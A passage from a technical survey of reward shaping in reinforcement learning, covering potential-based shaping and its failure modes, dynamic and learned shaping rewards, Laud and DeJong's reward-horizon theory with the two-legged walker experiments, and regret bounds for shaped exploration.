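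A potential that is too pessimistic can also leave the agent much worse off than no potential. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent must find a goal and its initial values are too low, the time to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially. For small tasks, Wiewiora advised setting the initial values in the table directly instead of shaping. This has no direct equivalent when a neural network estimates the values, because nobody can set its output state by state.

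The ideal potential Φ is the optimal value function V*, the best expected return available from each state. With Φ = V*, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so in principle the agent need look only one step ahead. Training is only needed when V* is unknown, so Ng and his co-authors used rough estimates of it. In a grid where each move earned a reward of −1 and went as intended with probability 0.8, they set Φ to minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that estimate, and reported that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

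### Where an episode ends

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes only if the task never ends. In most experiments the task does end, and the agent can influence which state it ends in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this is enough to break the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

Suppose the agent starts in a state with potential 0 and can leave by exit X, which gives a reward of 1, or exit Y, which gives none. X has potential 0, but the designer has given Y a potential of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking Y now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so Y becomes the optimal exit. In Grześ's own example, one exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the wrong exit at any discount factor above about 0.1.

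The solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but that does not work. If a corridor with a potential of 5 leads to Y, the agent receives a shaping reward of 4.5 on entering the corridor, and it keeps that reward if the last move has no shaping reward. With a potential of zero on Y, the last move gives a shaping reward of −5, so the discounted shaping rewards sum to 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

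Shaping also needs care when a time limit cuts off an episode. Grześ treats the last state as terminal for that episode, so its potential is zero there and keeps its usual value elsewhere. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) treats a timeout as an interruption and keeps the ordinary potential. The choice hardly affects the theory in that paper's setting, because with γ at 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

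Setting the potential of terminal states to zero has a side effect. Many designers define the potential as minus the distance to the goal, which makes it negative in every nonterminal state. Entering any terminal state, even a fatal one, then earns a positive shaping reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid through a single gap in a line of lava, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying is never optimal, because the shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total whether it ends in the lava or at the goal. But an untrained agent has not learned this yet, and shaping with straight-line distance more than doubled the deaths early in training.

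### Potentials that change during training

Many practical systems revise the potential as they learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The sum still telescopes, because the potential added when the agent enters a state is the same value subtracted when it leaves. If the program instead looks up both potentials again at each step, these values no longer match and do not cancel.

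Laud had argued that the potential must converge before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never converged, in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. One version drew a random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a state. Another drew it between 0 and the agent's distance from the goal, which on average encouraged the agent to move away. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route under both versions, though more slowly than without shaping.

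Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes, because no initial table can account for later changes. A changing potential can therefore pass on information that arrives during training, which a good first guess cannot. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, for example, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential. They proved convergence for tabular agents and found faster training on Atari games, although Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the method made learning worse in some environments.

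The guarantee is weaker with several agents. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents could either take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, which earned 10 if their actions matched and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. Random shaping happened to increase coordination in this game because it changed how the agents explored.

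### Advice about actions

People often give advice about actions, such as "turn right here", and a potential over states cannot express it directly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. The sum still telescopes, but the optimal values now fall by Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another. To recover the optimal policy, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

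Leaving out that step can make good advice harmful. In the three-state task, let the potential be 3 for entering the goal from B and zero for everything else. Shaping lowers the value of entering the goal from 10 to 7, while going back first is still worth 8.1. An agent that compares these values directly avoids the action the designer recommended. Adding the 3 back to the value of entering the goal restores the correct order.

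Action potentials are still awkward to write. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and there is no discounting, the shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice has no effect. They wanted to let the expert write an ordinary bonus, called R† here, and have the algorithm convert it into a potential.

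Their method learns the potential as a second value function, alongside the main one, with −R† as its reward. When that function has converged, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′, a′)]

and moving the terms around shows that the average of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is R†(s, a). The agent receives the bonus the expert asked for, apparently in potential-based form. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if Φ starts at zero there is nothing to add back, and the optimal policy is safe. In the grid where the plain bonus had led to a loop, the converted bonus sped up learning. In the pole-balancing test, it beat three other kinds of shaping and reached the optimal policy reliably after about 30 episodes.

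The claim was wrong. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) traced the error to the telescoping sum. Counted from the start of training, the sum leaves −Φ₀(s, a), which is zero. But an agent's choice of action at time t depends on the rewards from t onwards, and those leave −Φₜ(s, a), which by then is not zero and differs between actions. The flaw can also be seen without the algebra, because if the shaping reward ends up equal to the bonus on average, the agent ends up maximising the native reward plus the bonus, as it would if the bonus were added without conversion.

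The original experiments used only helpful advice, so they did not reveal the problem. Behboudian and her co-authors built a grid of four squares with a reward of 1 at the goal, and an "expert" who gave a bonus of 1 for each move away from the goal. With the converted bonus, the agent failed to learn the optimal policy, even when they raised the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.5.

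Their first repair added the current Φₜ(s, a) back when choosing actions. This restored the optimal policy under bad advice, but with good advice the agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential starts at zero and becomes more negative as the bonus accumulates. The correction uses the latest, most negative value, while the rewards already received reflect earlier, less negative ones, so it overshoots and discourages the recommended action.

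Behboudian and her co-authors then gave up on changing the reward. Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), learns the main values Q from the native reward alone and learns Φ from the advice as before. When it acts, it picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero over a set number of episodes. Subtracting Φ favours the recommended actions because Φ is the negative of the accumulated advice. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent continues learning without any influence from the advice. PIES found the optimal policy in the four-square grid despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned faster than an unaided agent in the larger grid and in pole balancing.

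Those results depend on knowing how good the advice is. In the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried several decay periods for each expert, then reduced the weight over 5 episodes for the bad one and 50 for the good one. A designer who cannot judge the advice has to use one period for both cases. A poor choice does not change the eventual policy, but it can slow learning.

### The same optimum, learned at different speeds

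The theorem applies only to the policy that learning would eventually converge to. Most agents stop training long before they converge, and until then they learn from single rewards and short stretches of experience, in which the potentials have not yet cancelled.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the initial values in the agent's table matter, even with the ideal potential, Φ = V*. They varied only these values in a 25 by 25 grid. With initial values of 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. With initial values of 0, it converged fast but took much longer to become stable.

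On the first update, an action's value rises, making the agent more likely to repeat it, only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial value. With Φ = V*, the best action earns a shaped reward of exactly zero. If values start at 1, even the best action's value falls, so the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times. If they start at −1, a mediocre action's value can rise above those of untried actions, and the agent sticks with it. If they start at 0, a good action's value does not change, so the agent cannot distinguish it from an untried one. The best starting point is slightly below zero, where the values of good actions rise and those of bad actions fall.

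Resetting the initial values is hard with a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state changes each ordinary reward by b and leaves the preferences between those states as they were. If the native reward is r on every ordinary step, the right shift is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the initial value. They tested this in a grid with an essentially perfect potential, based on the distance to the goal, and tried three initial values. When the only native reward was at the goal, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps with the matching shift and with no other.

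When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift was again the only one that could work, but each run either succeeded very quickly or failed altogether. The cause is the rule that terminal states have a potential of zero. With γ at 0.95 and a table initialized to zeros, cancelling the reward of −1 means lowering the potentials by 20. The rule also applies to a state where the time limit ends an episode, so an agent that runs out of time receives an extra reward of 20. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

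Müller and Kudenko then trained neural networks with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, ten times for each shift. In Cart Pole, another pole-balancing task, each step gives a reward of 1, so the formula gives a negative shift. Agents learned faster and found better policies with shifts of zero or below than with no shaping, while with positive shifts their performance stayed close to zero throughout. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, each step gives a reward of -1 and the formula gives a shift of about 1. Agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did best with 1. Within each task, all these potentials rank the ordinary states identically and have the same optimal policies.

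Shifting does not fix every case. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran 160 training runs with PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy network alongside a critic network that estimates values. Their agents saw only a small window of the grid. On the lava task, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles than with no shaping, but a potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit. All 20 runs with a bonus that was not potential-based failed to learn their task. On a similar task with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller window moved in loops and never learned.

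Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one plausible explanation for the loops, that negative potentials reward an agent for standing still. Such an agent receives (1 − γ) times its distance from the goal on every step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to as much as 3.24 if the agent waits at the starting distance until the time limit, compared with about 0.1 over a successful episode of 20 steps. Discounting removes this advantage in theory, but PPO also rescales its rewards and learns from short sums of them. So they shifted the potential to give standing still a small penalty instead. The loops persisted, and their cause is still unknown.

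They also show why shaping can have little effect on methods like PPO. If the critic learned the shaped values perfectly, the potentials in its estimates would cancel those in the reward, and the signal that trains the policy would be the same as without shaping. Shaping can therefore affect training only while the critic is still wrong. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) took its potential from the mathematical solution to a trading game and trained five pairs of PPO agents, one of each pair with shaping. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and shaping helped in three of the five pairs. This almost ideal potential did not produce a reliable gain, though five pairs are too few to rule out a useful one.

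In robotics, potentials seem to help in a different way. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. To baseline rewards for following the commands smoothly, they added three common pieces of advice: stay upright, keep the body about 0.60 metres high, and keep the legs symmetrical. One version added the advice as direct bonuses, and another used the same three functions as potentials. They ran each version ten times and scored it on the baseline rewards alone.

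| Measure | Baseline only | Direct bonuses | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between the ten runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Average body height | not reported | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

Potentials gave slightly faster learning and slightly higher returns, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. The larger difference appeared when they varied the weight of each piece of advice from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct bonuses, heavier weights made the robot run less well in order to follow the advice, especially when the bonus was for staying upright, since a running body naturally sways and leans. The weights mattered far less with potentials. Consistent with this, the robot with direct bonuses stayed almost exactly at the instructed height of 0.60 metres, while the robot with potentials settled at a different height.

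Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover this experiment, because Jeon and colleagues used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward while the learner used a γ of 0.99. They left the potentials undiscounted because discounting them made training unstable. Müller and Kudenko's analysis may explain the instability. If potentials are positive, the discounted formula gives a negative reward for any improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential, and a robot that makes 100 decisions a second improves only slightly with each one. The undiscounted reward equals the discounted one plus 0.01 × Φ(s′), so the robot still received a direct bonus at one hundredth of the potential's weight. That bonus is small enough to explain why the robot behaved almost as the theorem predicts. Since any bonus that depends only on the state can serve as a potential without further design work, Jeon and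 colleagues recommend converting such bonuses wherever possible.

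## Shaping rewards adjusted by experience

The invariance theorem identifies added rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged, but it doesn't show how to find one that speeds up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that theory on this question is still limited and mostly tied to particular constructions. The explanation-based learning group at the University of Illinois gave an early answer. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, turned an explanation of walking into a shaping reward and set its numerical values from the agent's first experiences. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a theory of why such rewards help. Laud's doctoral thesis, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), extended both.

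### How far ahead the agent must look

The theory concerns delayed rewards. In the locked-door task, the agent's only reward comes when it steps through the door, on its fifth action. An agent that adds up only its next four rewards from the starting position gets zero whatever it does, so it cannot distinguish walking to the key from walking to an empty square. It can if it adds up five rewards, so the task has a reward horizon of five.

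Laud's exact definition allows for near misses. Let V_H(s) be the best return the agent can expect over the next H steps from state s, and let Q_H(s, a) be the same when it starts with action a. V and Q without the subscript cover the whole future. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that matters,

V_H(s) − Q_H(s, a) ≤ ε implies V(s) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2ε

An action that is nearly best over H steps is then nearly best in the long run. The definition also lets the probability of a mistake double. The 2003 version required the solution to the H-step problem to give exactly the best action, so it needed a separate condition to exclude nearly tied actions, which take a great many samples to tell apart.

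The states that matter, called the critical region, are those the agent can reach from its starting states while following one near-optimal policy. Laud compares the agent to tennis players, who don't practise returning a smash while facing backwards.

Laud and DeJong built an algorithm called Horizon-Learn around these two ideas. It takes H as an input and works outwards from the start:

1. In an unfamiliar state, try every possible policy for the next H steps, many times each.
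2. Fix the first action of the policy with the best average return, and mark the state as known.
3. In known states, take the fixed action, so that exploration moves on to the states it leads to.
4. Stop after a long enough run of episodes that pass only through known states.

A longer horizon H requires more episodes because it allows many more policies. With 16 actions and no randomness, there are 16 one-step policies and about a million five-step ones. The bound on the number of episodes grows exponentially with H and slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region. It does not depend on the total number of states, so adding a thousand rooms that no good policy enters would not change it.

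Other quantities can still make the bound large. It is inversely proportional to the probability of reaching the least likely state that the agent has to learn. Someone must also supply H or try 1, 2, 3 and so on, which requires an independent way to recognise an acceptable policy. The exponential is a worst case, however. In an open grid with four moves, only 2H² + 2H + 1 squares lie within H steps, and Laud expected that an algorithm sampling states instead of policies could learn there in polynomial time.

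The proof also undercounts the policies when actions have random outcomes. For |A| actions with up to b outcomes each, the proof counts at most b^(H−1) × |A|^H policies, but a policy can respond to each outcome differently. Two actions with two outcomes each give 128 three-step policies, while the formula gives 32. The exponential form probably still holds, because a single sample can count towards every policy that would have made the same choices. However, Horizon-Learn as published samples each policy separately.

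### Opportunity value

Under Laud's second requirement, a shaping reward *induces* a horizon of H only if an action that is nearly best over H steps with the shaping reward is also nearly best in the long run under the native reward. Without this requirement, a designer could attach an enormous reward to an action picked at random, and the task would have a horizon of one but the wrong optimal policy.

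Opportunity value meets this requirement with H = 1. It is the change in the agent's long-run prospects from one state to the next:

OPV(s, s′) = γV*(s′) − V*(s)

This is potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, Φ = V*. In the locked-door task, V* is 0.656 at the start and 0.729 on the key's square, so walking to the key has an opportunity value of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0. Walking to an empty square leaves V* at 0.656, so its opportunity value is 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.656 = −0.066. The agent can therefore distinguish the two moves after one step instead of five.

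Laud also proposed a scaled version that multiplies R + OPV by k to widen the gaps between actions. He tested it with Q-learning on a 100 by 100 grid where moves sometimes went astray, and he initialized the Q-table with random values between −75 and 75. Without shaping, agents needed about 19 million actions to learn a policy that reached the goal in under 5,000 steps. Agents given opportunity value, at every scale he tried, had policies within a few hundred steps of the optimum after 2 million actions.

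In the same grid, Laud built potentials that induced a chosen horizon and no shorter one. Learning slowed with each increase from one to ten. At the maximum of 198, the length of the shortest path, it was about as slow as with no shaping. However, a horizon of 100 gave slower learning than 125 or 150, which Laud attributed to the larger reward at the far end of the longer stretches. The potentials with longer horizons also contained less information about the true values, so the test does not isolate the effect of delay.

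To reduce how much of V* a designer must know, Laud first gave exact values only to lines of squares H steps apart and a low default value to the rest. This still sped up learning, but the benefit shrank as H grew, because random slips were then more likely to make the agent miss a line and receive an undeserved penalty.

### Getting the numbers from experience

People often know what good behaviour looks like but cannot quantify it. In dynamic shaping, the designer uses this knowledge to choose the form of the shaping reward, and the agent's early experience sets its parameters. Setting the parameters has to be much easier than learning the task itself, because the agent cannot settle on a policy while its rewards keep changing.

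Laud's simplest example uses the grid, where the goal is in the top right corner and the advice is that moving up or right is good. All potentials start at zero. After each move up or right, from s to s′, the program adjusts one of them:

Φ(s′) ← Φ(s′) + 0.5 [35 + Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)]

The adjustment stops when the move earns a shaping reward of exactly 35. The rewards always come from a potential, even as it changes, so the optimal policy does not change. Agents learned the task in about 800,000 actions, and in about 3.5 million when the advice covered only one of the two directions. Fixed potentials took about as long when they induced horizons of 12 and 34. However, the advice must not be circular. If it counts both a move and its reversal as progress, the two potentials raise each other without limit.

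### The two-legged walker

The harder test was a simulated walking machine with two rounded feet on stiff legs, joined by a horizontal bar. It can lean forwards and back, rock from side to side, and swing whichever leg is off the ground. Its motors are too weak to force it along an arbitrary path, so it has to build momentum by rocking and swinging in rhythm.

Each time the supporting foot changes, the agent chooses one of four rocking torques and one of four swinging torques. An episode starts from a standstill and lasts about a minute, or 30 choices. The native reward depends on the length of each step, so feedback is frequent, but it can be misleading because an overlong step may leave the walker in a position from which it can only shuffle or fall.

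The explanation behind the shaping reward is that steady walking combines a sideways rock with a swing of the free leg, each of a suitable size. This gives the form

F = −( |A_r − a_r| + |A_s − a_s| )

where a_r and a_s are the amplitudes of the rock and the swing in the latest step, in radians, and A_r and A_s are target amplitudes. The explanation does not give the targets. In static shaping the designer guesses them. In dynamic shaping a second piece of knowledge sets them, the rule that "scuffing feet is bad". Laud expressed it as a score for each step, namely the average walking speed minus the speed at which the swinging leg hits the ground.

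The program sets the targets as follows, with a method from the same group called phantom induction:

1. For the first 500 episodes, the walker acts at random and receives no shaping reward.
2. After each step, the program compares the shaping reward under the current targets with the reward that the scuffing score implies.
3. It divides the difference between the two targets. The corrected pair is a "phantom" data point, because the walker never took a step with those targets.
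4. The average of the phantom points becomes the new pair of targets. By episode 500 there are about 15,000 points, and the average has almost stopped moving.
5. From then on the targets stay fixed, and the agent learns from the native reward plus F.

The random actions expose the program to a wide range of steps, and withholding F protects the agent from poor early targets. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* counts a shaping reward as dynamic if it changes in response to information that arrives after learning begins. The walker's reward only just meets this definition, because it is adjusted before the agent receives it and then stays fixed.

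Laud compared the two kinds of shaping from four starting guesses. One guess was a "control" pair of numbers measured from the best policy the walker had learned without shaping. A designer would not normally have these numbers. Each condition used Q-learning and had 10 trials of 10,000 episodes. Without shaping, the walker quickly learned to stumble forward about 6 metres and then improved slowly to about 12.

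| Starting guess | Target rock, swing (radians) | Static shaping | Dynamic shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05, 0.2 | 3 m | 11.5 m |
| Medium | 0.1, 0.5 | 7 m | 11.5 m |
| Control | 0.15, 1.02 | 12 m | 12 m |
| Large | 0.3, 1.2 | 12.5 m | 13 m |

The small and medium static targets did worse than no shaping because they changed the optimal policy. Unlike potential-based rewards, their penalties never cancel out. Under the small targets, a walker using the control amplitudes loses 0.10 per step for rocking too far and 0.82 for swinging too far, or 0.92 in total. Good walking covers 12 metres in 30 steps, or 0.4 metres per step. If the native reward is the step's length in metres, good walking therefore earns about −0.5 per step, while a 3-metre shuffle that matches the targets earns about +0.1. Under the medium targets, good walking loses 0.57 per step, so a shorter gait again earns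 more. A better learner or a longer run would only have moved closer to the shuffle.

The large targets were also wrong by the control standard, yet they did slightly better than the control pair. They pushed the walker towards longer steps, which happened to be faster. A wrong target of this kind does little damage when its error encourages behaviour that the native reward also favours.

Dynamic shaping made the small and medium guesses work, and in every case the walker reached 11 metres sooner than without shaping. Performance dropped sharply just after episode 500, when the agent's rewards changed, and then recovered. The recovery depended on the scuffing rule being a good proxy for fast walking. No theorem guaranteed it, since F is not potential-based with either guessed or calibrated targets. A designer with a reliable guess would have done better to use it from the start, since calibration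 takes 500 episodes.

Laud repeated the comparison with random variation in the torques and a finer description of the walker, which raised the number of state-action pairs from 32,000 to 944,784. After 10,000 episodes, the walker covered less than 8 metres without shaping and more than 10 with dynamic shaping. The shaped walker had already beaten the best unshaped policy by episode 2,000. This shows that the shaping reward helps in a larger problem. It does not show that adjusting the reward helps, because Laud started from the large targets, which had worked well without adjustment, and did not run static shaping for comparison. He also divided F by four because unlucky steps in early trials led to penalties large enough to disrupt learning.

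### Delaying the feedback

Laud and DeJong also used the walker to test the link between delay and learning speed directly. They withheld their best shaping reward for a number of actions, then gave the agent the average of the withheld values as a single reward. The table shows when the walker first averaged 11 metres, over ten experiments per condition.

| Shaping feedback | Episodes to reach 11 m |
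|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The order is what the theory predicts, and the agent was an ordinary Q-learner with no knowledge of H. But the growth is far from exponential. With 16 actions, increasing the horizon from one to five multiplies the number of policies Horizon-Learn must sample by 65,536, while the walker needed less than twice as many episodes. Q-learning reuses what it learned about one state when it updates another, and the native reward for step length was available in every condition. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how much a designer will gain from more immediate feedback.

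Besides delaying the shaping reward, the experiment reduced its total. A walker that received the average of five values on every fifth action collected a fifth as much shaping reward as one that received all five, so weaker shaping may have caused some of the slowdown. Giving the walker the sum of the five values instead would have at least partly separated the two effects.

### Learning how far to trust advice

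Phantom induction needs a second rule, such as the one about scuffing, to correct the first. When there is no such rule, the native reward can serve as the judge. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a shaping reward f that somebody has supplied, of unknown quality, and multiply it by a learned weight z:

total reward = r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

A weight above 1 amplifies the advice in that state, a weight of zero ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it. The weights come from a two-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy for the total reward. At the upper level, the program improves the weights so that the resulting policy earns more native reward. Since the weights can all be zero, a perfect solution can't be worse than learning without the advice, but the approximate solution that training finds could be.

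The upper level poses the harder problem, because the weights affect the native reward only indirectly, by changing what the policy learns. One of the three methods that Hu and colleagues tried follows this chain through a single update. The lower level changes the policy's parameters θ to

θ′ = θ + α Σ g(sᵢ, aᵢ) Q̃(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where α is the step size, g is the direction that makes action aᵢ more likely, and Q̃ is the total return that followed it. Q̃ contains the weighted shaping rewards, so differentiating it shows how a small change in each weight would have altered θ′. The program then estimates how θ′ affects the native return, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A second method also keeps track of how the weights influenced earlier updates. The third feeds the weights into the policy network as an extra input, which makes the dependence direct.

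Hu and colleagues tested the methods on balancing a pole for up to 200 steps, with PPO as the underlying learner and 20 runs per condition. The native reward was −1 for letting the pole fall and zero otherwise. The helpful advice was a bonus of 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the lean. All the shaping methods did well with it, and in the version with discrete actions they kept the pole up for almost 200 steps, compared with 170 without shaping. In the version with continuous actions, some of the weights rose from their starting value of 1 to between 1.5 and 1.8.

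They then replaced the bonus with a penalty of 0.1 for reducing the lean. Adding this penalty directly kept performance low throughout training, and so did converting it with the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues. With learned weights, two of the three methods came close to the unaided learner's 180 or so steps in the continuous version and beat the unaided learner in the discrete one. The third reached only about 130 steps in the continuous version. The recovery happened because the learned weights were negative, and advice that is always wrong becomes useful once the program learns to reverse its sign.

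Random advice, with values between −1 and 1, is a better test because flipping its sign does not make it useful. With learned weights, the best result was about 170 steps with continuous actions and 150 with discrete ones. Both results were better than adding the random rewards directly, but worse than the same learner achieved with no advice.

When the advice was uniformly good or bad, the agent learned faster with a single weight for the whole task than with any of the three methods. Separate weights for each state were better only in an experiment where the advice was right when the pole leaned one way and wrong when it leaned the other. Such mixed advice is arguably the realistic case, since most rules of thumb have exceptions. In the locked-door task, for example, a bonus for fetching the key should have a positive weight when the door is locked and zero weight when it is open.

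Hu and colleagues also trained five simulated robots with a shaping reward for using little force, which often conflicts with moving fast. On the one-legged hopper, two of the methods first reduced the force, then raised it again once the native reward had fallen. Both ended with far better results than the alternatives.

The approach has a weakness that these tasks do not expose. The upper level learns from the native reward, and the usual reason for shaping is that this reward is rare. Until the agent first succeeds, every policy it tries has a native return of zero, so the weights stay at their starting value of 1 and bad advice applies in full when it has the most influence. The weights began to change almost at once in the pole task because the pole falls early and often, but they would not in a maze with a single distant goal. Behboudian and colleagues' fixed fading schedule does not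 depend on an early success, but it fades good advice as fast as bad.

In the two-level problem, the native return can also jump at one weight and stay flat on either side of it. In the three-state task, give the bonus of 3 for moving from A to B a weight of z. If z is below about 0.70, the optimal policy goes to the goal and has a native return of 9, but if z is above that, it loops forever and has a native return of zero. At the boundary both policies are optimal under the shaped reward, so the native return has no single value. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes reward shaping among its applications, therefore requires either a unique optimal policy at the lower level or a set of optimal policies that all score the same at the upper level. Because the native return is flat on either side of the boundary, solving the lower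 level completely before each adjustment would give no indication of which way to move z. Alternating small updates to the policy and the weights avoids this, because a half-trained policy still changes gradually with the weights.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the two levels but changes the upper level's objective. The lower level trains the policy on one set of environments with a shaped reward, and the upper level chooses that reward by the policy's score in separate validation environments. The shaped reward is allowed to change which policy is optimal in training, since the best policy there may exploit details that are absent elsewhere.

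In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) adapts the reward to the learner instead. An expert who knows the optimal policy and its values watches the agent's current policy and repeatedly redesigns the rewards to be as informative as possible for that policy. Two agents with different weaknesses therefore receive different rewards for the same task. Like opportunity value, this method assumes an expert who has already solved the problem. Devidze's third method drops the expert and has the agent learn its own shaping reward, with bonuses for exploration, which could help the agent reach its first success.

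### How much experience advice can save

None of these methods comes with an estimate of the training it will save. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) provide one for a different algorithm in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They describe earlier analysis as limited to policy invariance and mostly empirical observations, but this overlooks Laud and DeJong's 2003 bound. They also explain the benefit differently, as good advice letting the agent leave parts of the environment unexplored.

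The advice takes the form of an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value, and a number β measures its quality:

V*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s) for every state s

Multiplying the estimate Ṽ by β thus gives an upper bound on the true value. Gupta and colleagues build on UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the environment's transitions from counts, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and plans using both. Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, makes the bonus proportional to Ṽ so that it explores promising states more. It also caps the value of each state at βṼ(s).

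Most of the benefit comes from capping each state's estimated value at β times Ṽ. Suppose a corridor forks, the best return is 1 and lies to the right, and Ṽ on the left is 0.3. If β is 1.5, the left branch is capped at 0.45, so the algorithm abandons it after a few visits, along with every state it could reach only that way. If β is 4, the cap is 1.2, which is above the best return, so the algorithm has to explore the left branch thoroughly. The states that remain make up the effective state space.

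The result concerns regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the optimal policy over T episodes. The leading term in the bound grows with

√( |S_eff| × |A| × T )

where |S_eff| is the number of states that survive. Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per episode, which depends on |S_eff| / T. If the advice eliminates half the states, the agent therefore needs about half as many episodes to reach the same average, as far as this term goes. A good estimate also replaces one factor of the episode length H with the usually smaller β times the largest value of Ṽ. (H here is the length of an episode, and not the reward horizon.)

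The two theories have different criteria for good advice. Laud and DeJong require it to rank nearby choices correctly within a few steps, and the numbers themselves do not matter. Gupta and colleagues require that its estimates never be too low by more than a factor of β, and the advice helps to the extent that they are clearly low in states off the optimal path. An estimate of zero in a state on the optimal path violates this condition for every β, but it can be acceptable under Laud's theory if the agent passes a state with a better estimate soon afterwards.

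Gupta and colleagues also disagree with Laud about which tasks benefit most from shaping. In a single long corridor with a reward at the far end, the reward horizon is the length of the corridor. Opportunity value would cut it to one, so on Laud's account shaping should help enormously. On Gupta and colleagues' account there is little to prune, because every state lies on the way to the goal. Their simulations supported this account, as shaping helped much less in a single corridor than in a double one, where the agent started in the middle and the whole right-hand side was irrelevant.

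The disagreement comes mostly from the baseline. UCBVI seeks out states it has not visited, so it reaches the end of a corridor without help. Laud's Q-learner takes a random action one time in ten and otherwise follows its current estimates, which are uninformative until the first reward. Delay is therefore a serious obstacle for Laud's learner but a minor one for UCBVI. Gupta and colleagues point out that much applied work uses shaped rewards and no dedicated exploration method. For those agents, the reward horizon is probably the more relevant measure. For an agent that already explores systematically, the designer should ask which regions the advice can rule out.

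The bounds for Horizon-Learn and UCBVI-Shaped do not apply to the usual practice of adding F to the reward of a standard learner, because Horizon-Learn samples whole policies and UCBVI-Shaped uses the advice to set bonuses and caps. UCBVI-Shaped also assumes that the reward function is known and keeps a separate count for every state and action, so it suits small mazes better than robots.

In those mazes, using both the scaled bonus and the cap gave the lowest regret, and the cap alone usually came second. Estimates with a β of 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but very poor ones slowed learning, especially in corridors, where the agent cannot avoid a bad estimate on the only path to the goal. Gupta and colleagues also removed the need to know β in advance by using a selection algorithm that tried several values during learning and favoured those with higher returns. It did about as well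 as an agent with the correct β, though its performance declined as the estimates got worse.

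## Plans, subgoals and automata as shaping rewards

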